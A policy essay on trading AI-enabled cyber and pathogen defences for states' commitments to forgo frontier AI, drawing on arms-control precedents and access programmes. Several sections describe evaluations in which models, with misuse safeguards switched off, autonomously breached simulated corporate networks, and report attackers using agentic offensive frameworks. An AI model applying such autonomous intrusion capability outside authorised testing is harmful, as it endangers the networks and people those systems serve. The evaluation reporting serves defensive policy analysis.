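# Sharing Defensive AI in Cybersecurity and Biosecurity with States That Forgo Frontier AI

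## What would be shared, with whom, and in return for what

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day. In practice, companies in the United States and China build them. Some proposals in AI governance would have other countries agree not to build such models, on the ground that every additional developer adds to the chance of an accident or a theft. But people can use frontier models to break into computer systems, and may come to use them in making biological weapons. A country that has agreed not to build these models could face such attacks with nothing comparable of its own. One proposed remedy is to give the country defences against attacks made with frontier AI in return for forgoing it.

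Here, a frontier state is one that hosts developers of the most capable models, and any other state is a non-frontier state. A restraining state is a non-frontier state that has agreed, or might agree, not to develop frontier AI. Shared defences are the AI-enabled defensive help that one state, or its firms, gives to another.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government might use the gains from AI as a bargaining tool, suggests offering competitor states "defense-dominant narrow AI models" in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk AI development. Narrow models are built for one purpose, and defense-dominant models are more useful for protecting than for attacking. The proposal is aimed at rivals such as China, but the same bargain could extend to the far larger number of states that have no frontier developer.

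A state could, for example, promise not to train models above some level of capability, or it could accept limits on hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would do for advanced AI chips what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. Under that treaty, most states renounced nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. In an AI agreement, shared defences would take the place of that help.

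### Terms from computer security and biology

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its developers never intended, such as reveal data or run an attacker's commands. A flaw the developers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to break into a system. A patch is the developers' fix for a flaw. It protects a machine only after the machine's operator installs it, and the time this takes is the patch lag.

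A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model independently, for any purpose. A supplier that gives a state the weights cannot take them back. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and the state sends requests over a network, so the supplier can monitor use and end it.

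Pathogen sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters in the genetic material of a virus or bacterium from a sample, such as a patient's swab or sewage. Laboratories use the sequence to identify the organism and see how it has changed.

### Four kinds of help

Of the kinds of help that could be shared, finding software flaws is where the evidence of AI's usefulness is clearest. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme giving selected organisations early use of the company's Mythos Preview model, describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing tool built into many other programs. Automated tests had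 run the faulty line five million times and never exposed the mistake. The maintainers have since patched both flaws.

Those patches also show why defences are hard to use as a bargaining chip. The OpenBSD fix protects everyone who installs it, whether or not their government has signed anything, so a supplier cannot easily reserve it for states that forgo frontier AI. The supplier can instead offer those states a search for vulnerabilities in software that only their own country runs, such as its tax system or hospital records, which nobody else will check for them.

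Patching is the second kind of help, and the better the first kind works, the more patching is needed. Major technology firms now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in October 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave these figures when he launched the agency's annual report. AI can write fixes as well as find flaws. OpenAI offers its models to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak, for tasks that include developing and testing fixes.

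Threat detection means noticing an intruder who is already inside or trying to get in. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November 2026, describes work with the NATO agency that runs the alliance's communications networks. Investigating suspicious activity is one of the uses Daybreak covers. NATO has put as many as 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through OpenAI's models in a month. In the same month, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help, as Tucker reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). Token counts measure how much people use a tool, not how many intrusions it caught.

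Pathogen surveillance is the biological counterpart. The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system uses software to sort news articles and other public reports from around the world, which helps analysts spot possible outbreaks early. Sequencing then identifies the cause. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, laboratories abroad could design tests for it without waiting for a sample. Unlike with the other kinds of help, the supplier has a direct interest in surveillance working well abroad, because an outbreak that health workers stop in one country does not reach the next.

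### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

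In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They urged organisations to adopt AI for defence and to patch faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The warning mattered mainly because of who signed it. As Reuters noted in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026), it was light on details and mostly restated standard security advice.

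On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack by itself, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security teams had built such frameworks to test their own defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but for now they are noisy and therefore easy to detect.

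But none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. David Chismon, who co-wrote the warning, had recently said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, some of the defensive AI that a state would receive for forgoing frontier AI does not yet exist in a reliable form.

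On 1 December, AISI published the result of its hardest test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test used a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to recover the stored form of the research division administrator's password, which would give it control of that division's Windows machines.

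OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

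*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked patches from the preceding months. A router set-up mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results further.

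The result therefore comes nearer to measuring what an attacker could do with such a model, stripped of its safeguards, against an organisation with good equipment and nobody on duty. It does not measure what a criminal can do with an ordinary subscription. A government ministry in a country with few security specialists may be close to that organisation's position, and $168 is too little to deter an attacker. How soon attackers will have such a model depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that these trailed the leading models in cyber ability by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the leading models' more recent jumps.

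According to the two British findings, basic precautions would have stopped most of the autumn attacks, but in the December test the two newest models always compromised a network that followed many of the best practices. A restraining state deciding what to ask for would want to know how soon attacks like those in the test will become common, and nobody has a good estimate.

### What exists and what is only proposed

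A good deal of defensive help already crosses borders. Companies run access programmes such as Project Glasswing. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 after negotiations over access, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Alliances provide another channel, as NATO's arrangement with OpenAI shows. Governments and foundations also provide aid, paying for training, equipment and laboratories in poorer countries. Anthropic's gift of $4 million to open-source security organisations is similar, since anyone who uses the software benefits.

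Companies at first gave access to a small group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) counted 12 Glasswing partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and over 40 other organisations that Anthropic had not named. The US government and AISI also had access, and the European Commission had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Most other governments and central banks had no access. Some might try to bargain for it, and Chatham House mentions public data, energy resources and preferential treatment as things a country could offer an American or Chinese AI company.

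That bargain would differ from the exchange at issue here, because the country would provide data or electricity and remain free to build whatever AI it liked. Britain and the EU did not renounce frontier AI to obtain their existing access either.

No state appears to have given up frontier AI development in return for defensive AI. A limited search of public sources found proposals and grants of access, but no such agreement. The search may have missed a confidential deal or a clause in a broader technology agreement.

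The written proposals are mostly general. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. It distinguishes three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as winning partners for agreements on AI. Defences offered in return for restraint fall under the third. Because some forms of sharing could create security risks, the report recommends starting low-risk forms immediately while negotiating more ambitious ones.

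An exchange would also need more than two parties, because governments sign treaties but companies own the models. An American company can supply a foreign state only as long as Washington allows it, as Anthropic's foreign users discovered when a US directive interrupted their access in June 2026. A state that forgoes frontier AI would therefore depend on a company being willing to serve it and a government letting the company do so. Chatham House thinks it unlikely that the next advance on the scale of Mythos will come from outside the United States or China. Most states would therefore be giving up an option they would probably never have used, though a few with money and researchers would be giving up a real one.

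There are four main positions on the offer. Supporters of the exchange hold that a state which forgoes frontier AI for the sake of common safety should receive protection in return, and that offering it will persuade more states to agree. Supporters of vetted access would give the strongest tools only to partners the supplier trusts, whatever those partners have promised about their own AI. Advocates of self-reliance think a state should build its own defences, alone or with others in the same position, because a foreign supplier can withdraw or misuse what it provides. Those who put basic security first expect most states to gain more from prompt patching, careful control of who can log in, and trained staff than from any frontier model.

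## The case for trading shared defences for restraint

President Eisenhower proposed a similar exchange for nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Other countries would get help with peaceful uses of the technology and, in return, forgo military uses. From 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled both the assistance and the monitoring. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sketches a comparable bargain for AI. The United States and its democratic allies would lead it, because they dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, but most states willing to accept the terms could join.

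### Chips for Peace and the argument for compensation

Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home through safety standards aimed at catastrophic risks. The states that gain most from AI would share its benefits, especially with members in the Global South. And members would keep outsiders from building or acquiring high-risk systems, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. These commitments support one another, because sharing compensates members for the burden of the rules and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting members that comply. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to frontier hardware and software.

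O'Keefe asks members to regulate frontier AI rather than forgo it, and does not single out defence as something to share. The benefits O'Keefe suggests are subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Recipients would take the lead in saying which they want, partly because some in the Global South feel that programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

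Once restraint means building no frontier models at all, though, the case for compensation quickly becomes a case for sharing defences. Money can make up for lost income, but it doesn't protect a government that wants a frontier model because it expects to be attacked with one. Supporters of the exchange can therefore argue for it on practical grounds as well as fairness, because shared defences remove a reason to build frontier AI, while other benefits only give a state an incentive to ignore that reason.

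*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, explains why such a state needs an inducement. All states may gain from common safety rules, but each has reason to ignore them if it thinks they will hold back its own AI industry. Making access to AI's benefits conditional on joining changes that calculation, because a state that stays out gives up those benefits. Credible sharing also leaves states that "lose" the AI race better off. A state may do better by investing less in its own AI and taking the shared benefits than by competing in a race it will probably not win.

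The supplier also benefits from helping other states stop outbreaks and cyberattacks, because both can spread across borders. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares its data on objects in space with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions.

The collision warnings in that example would be hard to make conditional. Washington has its own reasons for preventing collisions, so a threat to stop the warnings would not be very convincing. Outbreak alerts would be weak leverage for the same reason.

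The offer could also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, giving the follower a reason to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. A government might also speed up its AI programme to get a better offer for stopping it, a risk that *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists under perverse incentives. Both problems look more serious for the minority of states that could plausibly catch up.

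Shared defences would have to compete with other inducements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals, whose incentives include benefit-sharing, joint research institutions and trade. It cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. Under one proposal it reviews, states that meet international AI standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that do not. A treaty can combine rewards with penalties, as O'Keefe's does by sharing benefits with members and imposing chip controls on non-members.

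*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) calls the bargain worth considering but takes no position on it. It argues that governments cannot yet promise the technology to anyone else because they have not worked out how they will relate to the companies that control it.

### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

How much a supplier must offer depends on what the recipient gives up. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between the two sides roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. Financial aid, monitored access to a model and better defences against bioweapons count as benefit-sharing. Power-sharing would include handing over the weights of a frontier model, transferring offensive weapons or granting a veto over how the leading models are developed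 and used. Justen admits that the line is fuzzy, since a very lucrative, irrevocable payment also shifts power.

Justen suggests giving competitors "defense-dominant" narrow models, which is meant to share the benefits of AI while the United States keeps its lead. In return, the competitor would halt high-risk development and promise not to steal the weights of American models. Evaluators can test a narrow model more easily than a general one, and such tools may also limit the damage if the recipient cheats. O'Keefe warns against any scheme in which a state could collect computing hardware and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. An intrusion-detection tool would help a departing state much less in building a frontier model, although attackers might still learn something from it.

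But benefits may not persuade a state to make a large sacrifice. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, Justen thinks China might fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep sole control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little to show for its restraint. At a time of high tension, China might even consider a pre-emptive attack on American data centres. To get China to agree, the United States might have to share power.

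Benefits may be enough to persuade many states to forgo frontier AI, because they have no frontier programme to close. States that fall between these and the frontier states are harder to win over. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. A government in that position could reasonably ask for more than a security tool, perhaps for a say in how the frontier states use their models.

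### Protection against the supplier itself

Shared defences are meant to protect a state that forgoes frontier AI from criminals and hostile governments. They do little to reassure it if the state it fears is the supplier, which knows the tools better than it does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses that fear from the American side, asking how the United States, if it alone had AI far beyond anyone else's, could convince its adversaries that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, an adversary might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining such an advantage.

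Most of their answers give a state more to lose if it breaks its promise. "Active Shields", which they list among speculative mechanisms, would instead make the promise physically hard to break. The idea goes back to Eric Drexler, who observed in 1987 that defence had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack. An active shield is a weapon built to fire only when it senses aggression, so its owner cannot use it to strike first. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the locks that prevent anyone from launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation. However, those locks restrain only individuals, and the military as a whole can still launch.

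The United States would keep the shields. Other states would receive reassurance, which Patell and Guest doubt would be easy to provide. Adversaries would need to verify that a given weapon really had the constraint, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States was not building replacements without it. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because otherwise the United States could attack with its other weapons. The decision system would have to withstand deception from both sides, since the owner has a motive to fake an attack to unlock the weapons and an enemy has a motive to hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations over the firing conditions, each government would favour the ones it secretly knew how to manipulate.

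Patell and Guest are more hopeful about simpler constraints. A missile that disables itself on entering another country's airspace has to determine its location, which is much easier than determining whether a war has begun. The nearest equivalent in computer security might be a tool that scans only networks the recipient has shown to be its own. Even so, they think these mechanisms are far outside what national security officials would now consider, and that the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today, so a state that forgoes frontier AI and fears its supplier cannot count on such a guarantee.

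### When the offer is worth taking

A simple calculation brings out what the recipient has to judge. Let A be the yearly loss a state expects from attacks. Shared defences would prevent a share e of that loss while the supply lasts, and r is the chance that the supply continues. The state could instead pay C a year for a national programme that prevents a share n. If the shared defences are free, the state can expect to save r·e·A by accepting them and n·A − C by building its own. The offer is worth taking when:

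r·e·A ≥ n·A − C

Suppose, with invented figures, that A is $1 billion, e is 0.5, n is 0.3 and C is $200 million. The national programme prevents $300 million of losses and costs $200 million, so it saves $100 million a year. If the supply has a 90% chance of continuing, the shared defences save $450 million a year on average, far more than the national programme. If the chance is only 20%, they save $100 million on average, the same as the national programme.

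If the supplier is reliable, the shared defences can be mediocre and still match the national programme. At r = 0.9, they need to prevent only about 11% of losses. The size of the threat also matters, though its effect is less obvious. The other figures in this table are the same as before.

| Yearly loss from attacks (A) | Net saving from the national programme | Chance of continued supply at which the offer ties |
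|---|---|---|
| $500 million | −$50 million | Any free offer that helps at all is better |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 20% |
| $2 billion | $400 million | 40% |
| $10 billion | $2.8 billion | 56% |

For a small state with modest losses, a national programme costs more than it saves, so even an unreliable offer is worth having. As attacks grow more damaging, the programme's fixed cost matters less, and the state needs a more dependable supplier. With these figures, the reliability threshold approaches 60%, the ratio of n to e. A state may therefore find the offer most attractive before serious attacks begin, and may later regret accepting it.

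The inequality may overstate the offer's value because it treats a lapse in supply as a return to having no defences. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a recipient more vulnerable than before it received help. Suppose a lapse costs the state in the illustration an extra $300 million a year because it has let its own specialists go. The offer then breaks even at r = 0.5 instead of 0.2. The calculation also leaves out whatever the state might have earned from frontier AI, which for most states is probably close to nothing.

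The main disputes over the exchange concern e and r. Those who put basic security first doubt that e is large in a country where nobody installs the patches, and advocates of self-reliance doubt r.

Another worry is that r may fall over time. Patell and Guest describe two ways a promise can weaken as AI advances. The state that made it may become so powerful that penalties which once mattered no longer do, and its intentions may change, if only because different people come to govern it. They suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest are writing about promises not to attack, but the same collateral could back a promise to keep supplying defences.

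### What earlier promises of protection delivered

Arms control offers three precedents for protecting those who forgo a weapon. The closest is Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 193 member states have renounced chemical weapons. A member may request help if it considers that someone has used such weapons against it or that another state's prohibited activities threaten it. *Article X*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, lists detectors and alarms, protective equipment, decontamination, antidotes and advice as possible forms of help. Members also keep the right to develop their own means of protection. An AI agreement could include the same right, so that a state forgoing frontier AI would face a less sharp choice between foreign help and a national programme than the inequality assumes.

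The procedure's formal deadlines are short. The organisation's director-general has 12 hours to forward a request to the states that have volunteered emergency help, and 24 hours to open an investigation, which should normally finish within 72 hours. The Executive Council must meet within a day of receiving the report and decide within another day whether to send further help. It decides by simple majority, so no single state has a veto. If there is sufficient proof of victims and the need is immediate, the director-general can send emergency help without waiting for the vote.

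The resources behind all this are small. According to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), the voluntary fund for assistance held €1,681,131 at the end of 2025, or about €8,700 for each member state. Only 48 members had ever paid into it. The treaty obliges every member to contribute money, sign an agreement to supply help or declare what it could provide, but only 82 had offered or given anything through the organisation since the treaty took effect in 1997. Only Iran and Peru have signed supply agreements. O'Keefe names funding as a persistent problem in arms control, and the fund is a fair example.

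Members mostly receive training. In 2025 the organisation ran 55 courses and other activities for more than 1,100 people, just over half of them online. This training meets a need, since 17 of the states that reported on their defences that year had no national protection programme or measures.

Ukraine provides the most demanding test so far. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Seeks Protection Against Possible Chemical Attack* reported that in April 2022 the United States confirmed a $250,000 contribution to the treaty's trust fund, earmarked for Ukraine, and France gave the fund $949,000. The United States was also sending protective equipment directly. Bila (2023), who headed the secretariat of Ukraine's national authority for the treaty, acknowledged that the organisation had provided training and detection equipment, and said that the trust fund would need constant funding. In 2025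 the organisation trained 136 Ukrainian experts and delivered seven more chemical detectors. Article X has therefore produced useful help over several years of war (a respectable r in the inequality), but only enough to supplement what Ukraine and its allies did themselves (a small e).

The promise in Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention is weaker. Members undertake to assist a state exposed to danger by a violation of the treaty, but only if the UN Security Council decides that the danger exists, and any permanent member can block that decision. The treaty has no counterpart to the OPCW that could investigate a request or keep supplies ready. No state is known to have invoked the article since the treaty took effect in 1975.

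Governments are still discussing how to make Article VII work. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), includes assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives August 2026 as the date of another meeting. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be worse for the recipient than it looks, because the United States and China would owe the help and could each veto it in the Security Council.

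The third precedent is an offer between rivals. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and soon began to speak of sharing the results with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he offered to put the promise into a treaty. Reagan described missile defence as a precaution against cheating that should threaten nobody, like the gas masks that countries kept after they had outlawed poison gas.

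Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, automated machine tools or even dairy machinery with the Soviet Union. He was estimating r from the supplier's record with much less sensitive goods. Governments weighing an American offer of defensive AI can estimate it from Washington's controls on chips and its interruption of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Sharing the AI Windfall* sensibly proposes making small promises about sharing AI now and keeping them, to build a better record before the stakes are higher.

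Gorbachev also had reason to fear the shield itself, because a country that could stop most incoming missiles might strike first and rely on its defences to stop whatever missiles the other side had left. He wanted the programme confined to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, and the Soviet Union received none of the technology. In 1987 the two governments agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, after Gorbachev stopped insisting that the deal also limit missile defence.

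## The case for giving access only to vetted partners

Supporters of vetted access think the United States should hold back its strongest defensive tools, at least at first, because in computer security the best defensive tools can also be used to attack. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a firewall is as useful to someone who wants to exploit the flaw as to someone who wants to fix it. An attacker can use the flaw at once, while a defender has to confirm it, write and test a patch, and install the patch on every machine that runs the software. If both got the model on the same day, the attacker would probably benefit first.

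In the spring of 2026, American developers previewed their newest models to trusted companies and the US government so that defences could improve before attackers had anything similar, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Safeguards against misuse were not an adequate substitute for limiting access because, as CSIS points out, attackers can get round the safeguards on commercial models and easily remove those on open-weight ones.

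### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has developed this reasoning into a procedure it calls differential access, in which a developer releases each capability more or less widely depending on the harm it could do. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by Christopher Covino and Shaun Ee, sets out three levels:

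- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly and encourages defenders to use them.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls who gets them and seeks out the defenders that matter most.
- **Deny by Default** is for capabilities that match those of a state's own hackers. Only a few selected defenders get them.

To choose an access level, the developer first tests what the model can do, including what others could make it do with further training or added software. It then sets a goal, such as giving researchers who look for software flaws a head start. Next it assesses how securely possible recipients can use the capability and how much the rest of society depends on them.

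A poor country's health ministry might do well on the second count and badly on the first. Millions of people depend on it, but an intruder who stole a login from the ministry could use the model too. Covino and Ee recognise that hospitals, utilities and government agencies may fall behind for lack of money and expertise, and they want the US government to offer American organisations grants, training and direct security services. A state that forgoes frontier AI and has the same shortages would need someone to pay for similar help.

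A developer can also set different levels of access within a single model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. A state outside the trusted group could therefore have the model but lack the capabilities it most needed for defence.

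### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main practical example. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and used it mostly to search their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners, based in more than 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

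Anthropic selected partners whose code would be catastrophic for others if someone attacked it successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic does not present this figure as an entry requirement, but only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants. An attack on the tax system of a country of five million would affect far fewer people, however badly it harmed that country.

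Most states, then, benefit from Glasswing through somebody else's membership. Many of the new partners are vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code that governments and other organisations around the world rely on. A ministry outside the programme can install a vendor's patches, as with the OpenBSD fix. But it can't use the model on its own programs, or to look for an intruder already in its network. CSIS recommends publishing general-purpose patches openly but notes that some vulnerabilities need custom ones.

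Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and said it was working towards general release. It held back because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough not to block defenders. To its knowledge, no developer had them. In the meantime it offered Claude Security, a product that uses its publicly available models to scan code and suggest patches. States outside Glasswing therefore had access to weaker tools. Anthropic considered verifying and patching flaws a tighter bottleneck than finding them, so even these tools may have found enough flaws to keep many of those states busy.

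### How Washington came to choose the partners

Anthropic and OpenAI at first decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models, lasting up to 30 days, before their public release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted. Ten days later, a directive stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

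Allies asked for a way round the restriction almost immediately. At the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, several delegations discussed access for "trusted partners" with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. One diplomat said that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The difference matters to a state that forgoes frontier AI. If countries can be trusted partners, its government can negotiate for membership and might offer restraint in return. But if only companies qualify, a state whose companies aren't important to anyone else has little to negotiate with.

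On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quoted Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that the administration was choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Foreign governments would have the same complaint, but they have no representatives in Congress to raise it.

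By July, officials had extended this control to the companies' partner programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). It reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The account rests on two people who spoke to CNBC. CNBC's own report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases.

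It is still hard to find out what the rules are. The administration finalised its framework for testing models in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. If American companies struggle to learn how to qualify, a small foreign state is unlikely to find it easier.

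In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited it to American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so British testers were evidently not excluded permanently.

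Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its AI Security Institute has been testing leading models before release for years. Supporters of vetted access can defend giving countries access in stages, because each extra recipient before American systems are patched adds some risk of a leak. A state that forgoes frontier AI should expect to get access after Britain.

The published rules probably understate how much control Washington has. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, even though the June order is worded as voluntary.

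### The cryptography dispute

Vetting a model's users is easier to justify than deciding who may know about a danger to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that second problem in late 2026, when their researchers, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They had not broken encryption, but according to VandeHei they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

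On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the problem was, while the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

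The NSA had also asked the companies to pause this research, and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had complied (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Jerusalem Post). The agency was considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, limiting what commercial users can do, and seeing any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

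Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts part of this. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and thinks careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographic methods have earned trust by surviving decades of open attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in people using more cryptography.)

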